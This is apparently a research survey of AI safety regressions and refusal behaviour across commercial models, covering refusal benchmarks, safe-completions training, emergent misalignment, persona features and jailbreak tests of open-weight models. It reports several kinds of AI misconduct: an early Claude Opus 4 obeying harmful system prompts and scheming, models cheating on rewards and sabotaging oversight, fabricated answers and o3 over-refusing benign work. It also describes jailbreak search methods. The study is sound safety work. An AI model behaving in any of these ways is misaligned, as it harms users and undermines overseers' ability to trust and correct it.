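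The Future of Free Speech used a smaller set of requests, chosen from mainstream political debate. In August and September 2025, it asked each of eight models for 24 sets of arguments and 40 Facebook posts, on subjects such as reparations for racism, transgender athletes and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or argued against the position the user had requested. The last column gives the results of a similar test in February 2024, which covered only three of the companies:

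| Model | Arguments accepted | Posts accepted | All requests | Company's 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

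The gains for Google and Anthropic are too large to be chance, though the think tank had expanded its set of requests since 2024. OpenAI's nine-point gain could be chance, since a score of 80% on 64 requests has a margin of error of about 10 points. This test and SpeechMap's show opposite trends for OpenAI. Both may be right, because SpeechMap includes many requests that its founder calls intentionally provocative, offensive or immoral, and a model can become stricter about those while becoming more open about ordinary politics.

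Refusal counts miss cases where a model answers but does not do what the user asked. *New Report* (2025), from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describes work with Princeton University researchers which found that some models, when asked for posts opposing a view, wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. Refusal counts can also exaggerate deliberate censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, notes that some of the replies it recorded as refusals came from models that did not know who the person was.

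The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, which summarizes the whole project, concludes that companies' design choices play a decisive role in what their models will write about politics. It reasons that the models' training data probably do not differ much, so the differences in what they will write must come from elsewhere. That is plausible for the American models, but the summary also says that no company discloses its data, so outsiders cannot check the premise.

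### Refusals that follow repressive laws

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, tested ten models from six companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, the Board asked the models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five, including Chile, Japan and the United States, do not. The Board sent its English requests from Australia and switched off the cloud providers' filters.

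On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about the freer places and 34% of those about the repressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. Llama 4's result shows how much Meta's figure of less than 2% depends on the choice of topics. GPT-5.2 refused nearly the same share in both groups, 23% and 24%. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests.

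The reasons the models gave for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in some replies it stated that it did not produce such material about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. The Oversight Board could not determine whether the cause was bias in the training data, a side effect of safety training or a deliberate restriction. A high refusal rate, like a low one, may therefore be unintended.

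### Lawful speech and help with abuse

People who want fewer refusals argue that refusing too many requests is itself harmful. The Future of Free Speech points out that hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots to learn and write, so refusing the same request in all those conversations narrows public debate. It proposes the standard that human rights law applies to governments, under which a restriction must follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. None of the seven companies with rules on hate speech stated a legitimate aim for them. On this view, a model is working as it should when it writes a lawful but offensive argument, and a test that counts the argument as harmful compliance reflects the tester's taste.

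SpeechMap's results support part of this case because they show how arbitrary refusals can be. AIM Research reports that models wrote an argument for traditional gender roles 61% of the time, but one for reversed roles 92.6% of the time. They argued for outlawing Judaism in 10.5% of cases, Christianity in 27.4% and witchcraft in 68.5%.

The last example also shows a problem with the argument. An essay in favor of outlawing Judaism is hateful even if the developer's policy permits it, and a model can reach 100% on SpeechMap only by writing it. Such a model follows its developer's rules but is more toxic than one that refuses. The law does not settle whether a model should write such an essay. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily said that a broad restriction on hateful but legal AI speech would violate constitutional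 protections. Those protections limit what American lawmakers can demand of xAI, but they are not a reason for xAI to want Grok to produce such speech.

Opponents of looser models argue that the same willingness helps people who intend harm. A citizen and a propaganda office might request the same Facebook post blaming one side for a war, and the model usually cannot distinguish between them. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) tested models on requests that such an operation might make. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests for any of the three task types. Within families, Llama 3 refused much less often than Llama 2, and Gemini less often than the smaller Gemma. Some of these lower refusal rates might well count as progress on a free-speech test.

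If a model refuses every request that scores above a single threshold, raising the threshold makes it answer more harmful requests as well as more contested but lawful ones. Suppose contested requests score 1 on average and harmful ones score 3. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 then cuts refusals of contested requests from 50% to 7%, but increases compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 31%. A developer can avoid this only by teaching the model to recognize contested speech as a separate kind of request.

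Comparisons between companies give some support to the idea that the two go together. In tests by Ford and colleagues, Mistral's Pixtral models produced harmful content most often and Anthropic's Claude models least often, and Mistral and Anthropic are also far apart on SpeechMap. Alibaba is an exception. It ranks next to Anthropic on SpeechMap, in 19th and 20th place, but its Qwen Omni gave harmful replies much more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same tests. Companies also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons are weak evidence.

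Evidence from individual models suggests that a model can accept contentious requests, such as those for political criticism, and still refuse harmful ones. The Oversight Board also asked its ten models to justify violence against leaders or write limericks endorsing it, and they refused 92% to 94% of the time. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write political criticism, but each must have refused at least a quarter of the requests about violence, since the ten models together complied with only about 7%. Grok 4 likewise accepted all 64 of The Future of Free Speech's requests within weeks of the model card in which xAI reported that it answered 0% of harmful ones. xAI ran the test behind that figure itself, with a refusal policy in the prompt, and the think tank may have used the model under different conditions.

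xAI probably linked refusals of contested speech to refusals of harmful requests by accident in Grok 4 Fast's original safety prompt. Sending both kinds of request to Grok 4.20 in both modes would be a good test of this link. If the mode that refuses more contested speech also refuses more harmful requests, one threshold probably governs both. xAI's model card gives only one figure for harmful requests, so it can't be used to compare the modes.

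### Safe-completions

OpenAI tried to avoid the trade-off by changing how the model handles borderline requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Its example is a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused completely when the user asked for the same facts slightly more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the specifications even when the question read like an exercise, but it referred the user to safety standards and licensed professionals and offered to draw up a checklist of questions for suppliers.

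The training has two stages. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply according to

reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete answer to a dangerous question might have h = 1 and s = 0, and would earn nothing. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview with h = 0.6 would earn 0.6. The model can therefore do better than refusing, but only with a reply that stays within the policy. Severe violations cost more than slight ones.

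OpenAI loosened the policy at the same time. It had previously told models to refuse anything resembling a request for advice or instructions on committing crimes. Under the new rule, the decision depends on whether the reply would make a crime materially easier to commit. For example, a model may now describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms, but it must still refuse a user who states an intention to do harm. GPT-5 therefore differs from o3 in both how it was trained and which requests it is supposed to refuse.

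To isolate the method's effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, then tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe-completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. Much of that gain comes from the scale itself, which automatically gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2.

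A language model graded these replies against OpenAI's own policy, which could have favored a model trained on that policy. The human evaluation is better evidence, since the reviewers did not see the policy or know which model had written which reply. On 2,000 prompts related to crime, they rated 90% of replies from the safe-completion version as safe, against 87% from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. For GPT-5 and o3, the safety figures were 90% and 85%, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

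The method's failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological threats, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Other researchers have since worked on similar ideas. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

A tester who counts refusals can easily mistake such a change for a regression. For example, an old model might refuse 80 of 100 dangerous requests and give harmful help with 20, while a new one refuses 30, gives safe partial answers to 60 and gives harmful help with 10. Harmful compliance has halved, but the share of requests not refused has risen from 20% to 70%. SpeechMap's scoring has the opposite effect, because it can count a partial answer as evasion and so make a cautious model look censorious.

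This does not explain all the bad results for GPT-5. Ford and colleagues' raters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both judged the content of replies and found more harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In the controlled experiment, safety also dropped slightly on malicious requests about crime, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

In OpenAI's pre-release tests, which also graded content, the fast version of GPT-5 had a problem closer to toxicity. It did significantly worse than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual material low in severity and promised improvements in both categories. The model did better than GPT-4o on requests about crime, which OpenAI credited to safe-completions. Safe-completions probably did not cause the decline on hate speech,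 because in the controlled experiment they made the model safer when users maliciously asked for hateful content. However, that experiment used a model that reasons before it answers, which the fast version of GPT-5 does not do.

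## Safety losses that came with training for other goals

A model can start refusing fewer harmful requests even if its developer has not changed the refusal policy. Developers retrain models to follow instructions more closely, handle images or reason at length, and each round of training can weaken the refusal behavior learned in earlier rounds. Google and OpenAI have published test results that may show such losses, and Anthropic traced one such loss partly to a missing dataset.

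### How one kind of training disturbs another

The same weights produce a model's refusals, its computer code and its poems. Training on a task moves the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on that task. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss for a new task, meaning the direction of change in the weights that would increase that loss fastest. Let g₂ be the gradient of the loss for refusing harmful requests. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η × g₁, which changes the refusal loss by about

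−η × (g₁ · g₂)

If the two tasks pull the weights in similar directions, g₁ · g₂ is positive and refusals improve as a side effect. If it is negative, refusals get worse, even though no training example had anything to do with them. Developers guard against this by mixing safety examples into the training. If those examples have a weight of λ relative to the new task, the change becomes

−η × (g₁ · g₂ + λ|g₂|²)

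and refusals stay the same or improve as long as λ is at least −(g₁ · g₂) / |g₂|². The formula describes one small step, and real training takes a great many. But it shows why the amount of safety data that protected one model may be too small for its successor, if the successor's new goal conflicts more strongly with refusing.

Training a model to follow instructions can conflict with training it to refuse, since refusing means not doing what the user asked. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives an example that doesn't involve harmful requests. OpenAI removed images and then asked the model questions about them, so the right response was to decline. When the prompt also required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.1 Thinking made up an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 88.8% of the time. With a looser format, the rates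 were 34.1% and 54%. OpenAI attributes the increase to the model prioritizing the formatting instruction over declining to answer.

New types of input can also reduce safety, because a model that has learned to refuse a typed request may not recognize the same request in a picture. Mitra suspected something similar in Gemma 3. GPT-5.1 Thinking's safety score on self-harm prompts with images fell from 97.6% to 93.6%, which OpenAI called a regression. Its score on text conversations about the intent to self-harm barely changed. But OpenAI later checked GPT-5.2's failures on the same image test by hand and found that the automated grader had marked safe replies as unsafe, so some of GPT-5.1's apparent failures may also have been grading errors.

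### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025 and made the model generally available in June. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares both versions with Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated tests. The differences are in percentage points:

| Test | April preview | June general release | A plus means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 | Worse |
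| Safety violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 | Worse |
| Safety violations, image prompts | +9.6 | +12.9 | Worse |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 | Better |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 | Better |

Press coverage mostly reported the preview figures, which understate the regression in the finished product. For text prompts, the regression from Gemini 2.0 Flash was more than twice as large in the June release as in the April preview.

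Google says it had concentrated on instruction following, and that its new models were more willing to engage with prompts that older ones may have wrongly refused. The table is consistent with this explanation, because a looser refusal threshold would increase violations and also let the model carry out more acceptable instructions. The two versions of 2.5 Flash show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the June version following instructions better than the preview but violating policy more often. However, two versions are too few to establish a cause, and Google has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of instruction training.

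Greater capability does not explain the difference between April and June very well. The June version scored higher than the April preview on a test of graduate-level science (82.8% against 78.3%) but lower on competition mathematics (72.0% against 78.0%).

Google offered three reasons not to worry about the losses. Its staff reviewed the flagged replies and found that the overwhelming majority were either false positives from the automated judge or "not egregious". The real violations occurred mainly when users explicitly asked for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction. Finally, evaluators outside the development team ran separate "assurance" tests, with prompts hidden from the developers, and found the model about as safe as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

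False positives can account for the increase only if the judge misread the new model more often than the old one. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of acceptable replies from both models and catches every real violation, then

measured increase = (1 − f) × real increase

so the test would understate the regression. It is plausible that the judge did misread the new model more often, because a refusal gives the judge little to misread, while a chapter of a novel about a racist society gives it a lot. But Google does not report how many of the flagged replies were false positives.

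Creative writing is only a partial defense. Google's policy prohibits hate speech, and Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently wrote more of it than its predecessor when users asked. This is both toxicity and compliance with a harmful request, even if a villain in a story speaks the lines and the harm is slight.

Outsiders also cannot tell how large the regression was in relative terms, because Google gives only differences. An increase of 8.7 points would mean more than five times as many violations if Gemini 2.0 Flash broke policy on 2% of text prompts, but less than a third more if it broke policy on 30%. Google does not disclose the number of prompts either. If the rate rose from 10% to 18.7%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points with 500 prompts per model, and the regression would be clear. With 100 prompts per model, the margin would be nearly 10 points, and the increase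 could be due to chance.

The assurance tests are the strongest part of Google's reply, because the developers could not tune the model to prompts they had not seen. But Google summarizes the tests in one sentence and gives no scores. The tests may have shown no decline because there was none, or because they included few requests for hateful fiction. Google knew about the decline in the April preview and released a version with a larger one in June, so it accepted the June regression, whatever caused it in training.

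### Hate and harassment in the GPT-5 series

OpenAI offered the GPT-5 models of late 2025 in two main variants: Instant, which usually answers at once, and Thinking, which reasons first. Each variant had a setback on hateful content, but in different releases. The table shows the share of replies without disallowed content in OpenAI's deliberately hard conversations:

| Card | Older → newer model | Harassment | Hate |
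|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking → GPT-5.1 Thinking | 81.5% → 74.7% | 88.3% → 83.9% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant (October version) → GPT-5.1 Instant | 74.5% → 83.6% | 80.6% → 89.7% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking → GPT-5.2 Thinking | 74.9% → 85.9% | 82.4% → 92.3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant → GPT-5.2 Instant | 83.6% → 77.0% | 89.7% → 80.2% |

OpenAI acknowledged "light regressions" in GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hate and sexual content, and said it was working on improvements. GPT-5.2 Instant's decline was larger, and its failure rate on hate nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 19.8%. OpenAI published those scores without commenting on them, and described the GPT-5.2 models as generally equal to or better than their predecessors. GPT-5.2 Instant's score on jailbreaks also fell, from 97.6% to 87.8%. OpenAI attributed some of the drop to grader errors and the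 rest to a regression on certain requests for help with illegal activity.

Neither card gives sample sizes or margins of error, but OpenAI tested some models more than once, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary. The October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 92.5% on extremism in OpenAI's October addendum, slightly below the August version, but 97.8% in the GPT-5.1 card about two weeks later, clearly above it. A difference of 4 or 5 points between two models may therefore reflect chance or a change in the test. GPT-5.1 Thinking's decline on hate falls within that range, its decline on harassment is somewhat larger, and GPT-5.2 Instant's decline on hate is about twice as large.

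A later test confirmed the last of these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results from a revised set of categories, in which GPT-5.2 Instant again scored about 11 points below GPT-5.1 Instant on hate. GPT-5.3 Instant had recovered only a little of that loss. These are the hate scores from three cards of 2026:

| Card | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
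|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, Thinking models | 80.8% | 92.7% | – | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| March, Instant models | 95.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% | – | – | – |
| August, Instant models and successor | – | – | 100% | – | 100% | 98.2% |

The Thinking models clearly recovered. In the July figures, every later model did much better than GPT-5.1. Those figures combine hate and harassment, which OpenAI merged because the categories overlapped.

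The Instant models probably recovered too, but the scores do not prove it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) gives GPT-5.3 Instant 100% on hate, although the same model received 86.8% in March. OpenAI must have changed the test, the grader or the model in between, and it warns readers not to compare scores across cards. The August card leaves out GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so they can't be compared with newer models on the same scale. The test also seems small, since several models scored 98.2% or 96.5% in August, which is what one or two failures in 57 conversations would produce.

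Hate scores improved, but scores on graphic or gratuitously gory content fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored about 60%. In September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in all its safety evaluations.

OpenAI has not explained why the hate scores fell. Instruction training is one possibility, but GPT-5.1 Instant got better at following instructions and its hate score also improved. GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on hate too, even though it followed formatting instructions when it should have declined to answer. If instruction training contributed to the setbacks, something else in the training must have outweighed its effect in these two models.

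Such tests can also miss a change. OpenAI found through other internal testing that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualized text, even though its score on sexual content in these tests had risen slightly, from 91.7% to 92.7%. OpenAI added safeguards in ChatGPT to compensate.

### A dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

Outsiders don't know what changed in the training of GPT-5.1, but Anthropic identified a specific gap in the training of Claude Opus 4. In tests before the model's release in May 2025, early versions often obeyed seriously harmful instructions in system prompts. When instructed to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, the model placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and searched at length for weapons-grade nuclear material. With other prompts, it gave advice on improvised explosives and attacks on infrastructure.

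Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The model had presumably learned to refuse harmful requests from users, but it had seen no examples of harmful instructions in a system prompt. Because system prompts take priority over users' messages, a model that hasn't learned when to refuse them can do more damage than one with a similar gap elsewhere in its training.

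Fortune (2025) linked the fix to the omitted dataset, but Anthropic did not think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to its training to correct the problem. The company did not report a test in which it restored only the missing data, so it is unknown how much of the problem the omission caused.

One evaluation used a system prompt with instructions to help a medical advice app sell sham products. Early versions of the model complied in almost every case, but the fix brought the final model back to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. Anthropic wrote that the released model would take such actions only very rarely, usually when someone had also written part of its reply in advance. Testing therefore caught this regression during development, and few users ever encountered it.

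Apollo Research, an outside safety organization, also tested the early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it even inside Anthropic. Anthropic thinks the model's obedience to harmful system prompts largely explains this too, because in most of the tests Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Apollo did not repeat the tests on the final model.

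Claude Opus 4's pretraining data also included about 150,000 transcripts that Anthropic had published from an experiment in which Claude played an AI with conflicting goals. The transcripts lacked the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. They caused an early version of the model to sometimes write as if it had received instructions from the experiment, such as to protect the interests of an invented chicken company. Anthropic removed most of this behavior by training the model on better replies to the same prompts. The company considers it very unlikely that the transcripts affected the model more broadly.

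### Was GPT-4.1 less aligned than GPT-4o?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Outside testers soon claimed that it was less safe than GPT-4o, but their evidence supports only a narrower claim.

*The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) describes tests by SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. SplxAI built a chatbot for a financial firm, wrote a long system prompt with a rule against each type of attack, and ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With the prompt unchanged, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often according to the article's summary, but three times as often according to its body. Some scenarios tested for harmful content and profanity, but others tried to get the chatbot to mention competitors or go off topic, which is not a safety failure for most users.

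The likely cause is instruction training. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-4.1 was trained to follow instructions more literally than earlier models, which tended to infer what a developer meant. A rule that GPT-4o interpreted broadly may therefore have covered fewer attacks with GPT-4.1. When SplxAI made the prompt's existing rules more explicit, GPT-4.1 still failed three times as often as GPT-4o. However, the edited prompt also dropped a section that told the model to treat suspicious input critically, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more explicit rules. A prompt that SplxAI wrote from scratch worked much better, but took four to five hours to develop, according to CyberScoop. GPT-4.1's weakness in this test was therefore largely due to a mismatch between the new model and the old prompt, but a company that switched models without rewriting its prompt would still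 have had a less secure chatbot.

The other claim concerns a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* reports that the AI researcher Owain Evans found more misaligned answers from this version than from GPT-4o, on subjects such as gender roles. This suggests that GPT-4.1 was easier to corrupt than GPT-4o, which matters to companies that fine-tune the model. It does not show that the released version gave such answers.

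In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested the released models. They had a version of Claude without safeguards write system prompts and play users in about 1,250 long conversations with each model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged it. The two models gave recipes for methamphetamine and bombs and advice on planning terrorist attacks, in most cases after a simple direct request. Bowman and colleagues did not rank either model as worse than the other on misuse, but they found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were especially likely to end up encouraging users who seemed delusional. Claude Opus 4 also cooperated with some harmful requests, though less fully and usually only with a more elaborate pretext, so Anthropic's fix had not completely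 removed the problem.

### Emergent misalignment

Evans's result belongs to a line of research that began when Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on code with security flaws. The training covered only programming, but afterwards the models gave malicious or toxic answers to ordinary questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two controls. Neither training on secure code nor training on the same kind of flawed code presented as educational had this effect. The effect therefore depended on the model learning to give bad code to someone who had no apparent reason to want it.

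Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested how general it was. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. The model became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any of the eight fields, but not after training on correct ones. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

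The team repeated the experiment with a helpful-only GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before the new training, this version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. A model without refusals can therefore be very permissive without being broadly toxic. Training on bad advice made the helpful-only model about as misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o, so existing safety training gave little protection.

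Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the data. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code, 75% of the examples had to be bad. A developer would probably notice that many errors in a dataset it had checked, but might miss them in one it had bought or generated automatically.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) later found high rates of misaligned answers in three other models, which were fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. On 168 questions from outside those fields, each answered eight times, the rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

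A misalignment rate of about 5% is weak evidence that malicious data made a model malicious, because training on harmless data can produce similar rates. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, describes models trained on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on a taste for toilet humor, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with deliberately bad code. *Position* concludes that harmless changes in training data can also cause emergent misalignment. Another possible explanation is that any unusual training makes a model's answers a little odder, and an automated judge labels some of the odd ones misaligned. Rates of 27% to 35% are hard to explain in either of these ways.

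### Persona features

To find out why narrow training has such broad effects, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it down into features. Each feature tends to be active when the text involves a particular concept. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened each one while the model wrote its answers, a technique called steering, and kept the ten with the greatest effect on misalignment.

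The team named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and weakening it made the corrupted models behave better. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. When the new training data consists of bad advice, the model can easily predict it by making a malicious character more active. That character also has opinions about women, money and power, which appear in answers to unrelated questions. In the steering experiments, the researchers changed the feature directly and observed the effect, which supports this account more strongly than a correlation would.

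In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. The harmful training strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in previously well-behaved models. The team also searched a million web documents from a public pretraining dataset for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

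Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had corrupted with insecure code and trained it on good code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. The toxic persona feature can also give early warning, since its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misalignment appeared in the model's answers to the 44 questions.

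These experiments probably do not explain the regression in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Emergent misalignment produces malicious answers to innocent questions, whereas Google found hateful text mostly when users had explicitly asked for it. Any connection to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would be a guess, because OpenAI has not said what those models wrote in the failed conversations or whether it checked these features. The research is most relevant to GPT-4.1, which Evans tested, though only in a fine-tuned version.

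Grok's posts of July 2025 resemble the output of a toxic persona more than any of these cases do. xAI says that it changed only the instructions, but a prompt can activate a toxic persona feature without new training. Wang and colleagues found that the feature also becomes very active when a jailbreak has the model play a character. No one has published a test of whether Grok 3 has such a feature or whether the July instructions activated it.

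### Reasoning training

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI states that reasoning helps its models follow safety policies and resist jailbreaks, since they can consider the rules before they answer. But a reward for solving math problems does not teach a model when to refuse. If a developer adds no safety examples, λ in the formula above is zero, and the model keeps refusing harmful requests only if the new training happens not to conflict with that behavior.

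Wang and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for bad code or for wrong advice on health, law or cars, and it became misaligned in many of these fields. A version that OpenAI had trained without safety data became much more misaligned than the ordinary one. Safety training therefore gave some protection against harmful reinforcement learning, though it had given almost none when GPT-4o was trained on written examples. Some of the misaligned models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy persona".

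Because real reasoning training rewards correct answers, this experiment shows only what a badly flawed reward can do. The same team ran a more realistic test on a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems, which often happens by accident in reinforcement learning. The model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. This evidence suggests that flawed rewards in reasoning training are more likely to make a model dishonest than hateful.

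A direct test of whether ordinary reasoning training weakens refusals would start with two copies of a model that reliably refuses harmful requests. Researchers would train both on the same mathematics and programming problems, add safety examples for only one, and compare how many harmful requests each copy answers before and after training.

Released models differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to replace that test, but the comparisons do rule out a uniform effect. In tests by Bowman and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted misuse much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason first, but o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, did not. On OpenAI's hate scores, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant, while GPT-5.2 Thinking did much better than GPT-5.2 Instant. SpeechMap found that Grok 4.20 completed far more contentious requests in its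 reasoning mode than in its other mode.

Part of o3's resistance may also have come from a stricter refusal threshold rather than better judgment. It refused acceptable requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, more often than any other model in the exercise. Claude Sonnet 4, which was similarly cautious about misuse, did so in less than 1%. In one conversation, o3, acting as a security assistant, refused even to review a requirements document.

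## Open-weight releases with weak safeguards

When OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualized text, it added safeguards in ChatGPT to compensate. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that for people who run their own copies, so if training left the model with weak refusals, every copy has them until someone adds safeguards. The best-documented case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

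### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Once a developer publishes the weights, whoever runs the model chooses its filters and system prompt. A hospital may add strict filters, while someone at home may use none. A safety score for an open-weight model therefore means little unless the testers state which filters and system prompt they used.

Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals the developer trained into them. For this reason, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats its results from prompting alone as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

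Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and xAI could switch off Grok's text replies during the scandal. DeepSeek has released better versions of R1, but it cannot replace the copies people downloaded in January 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that the growing hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

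### Fifty requests and no refusals

On January 31, 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 attacks. They drew the harmful requests at random from HarmBench, the public set that Mitra later used on Gemma. For each request, an algorithm searched for a jailbreak that would get the model to comply, and the team counted the attack as successful if the search found one. The assessment cost less than $50. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, gives the attack success rate for OpenAI's o1-preview as 26%, or 13 of the 50.

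In other tests, R1 refused most harmful requests when the tester asked plainly. The 100% rate came from Cisco's algorithm, which searched for a weak point in each case, and a model that usually refuses can still fail such a search every time.

SecurityWeek reported that the remaining models in the test had attack success rates between 36% and 96%. A rate of 96% is 48 requests out of 50, two fewer than R1, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The test therefore clearly separates R1 from o1-preview, but not from the weakest of the other models.

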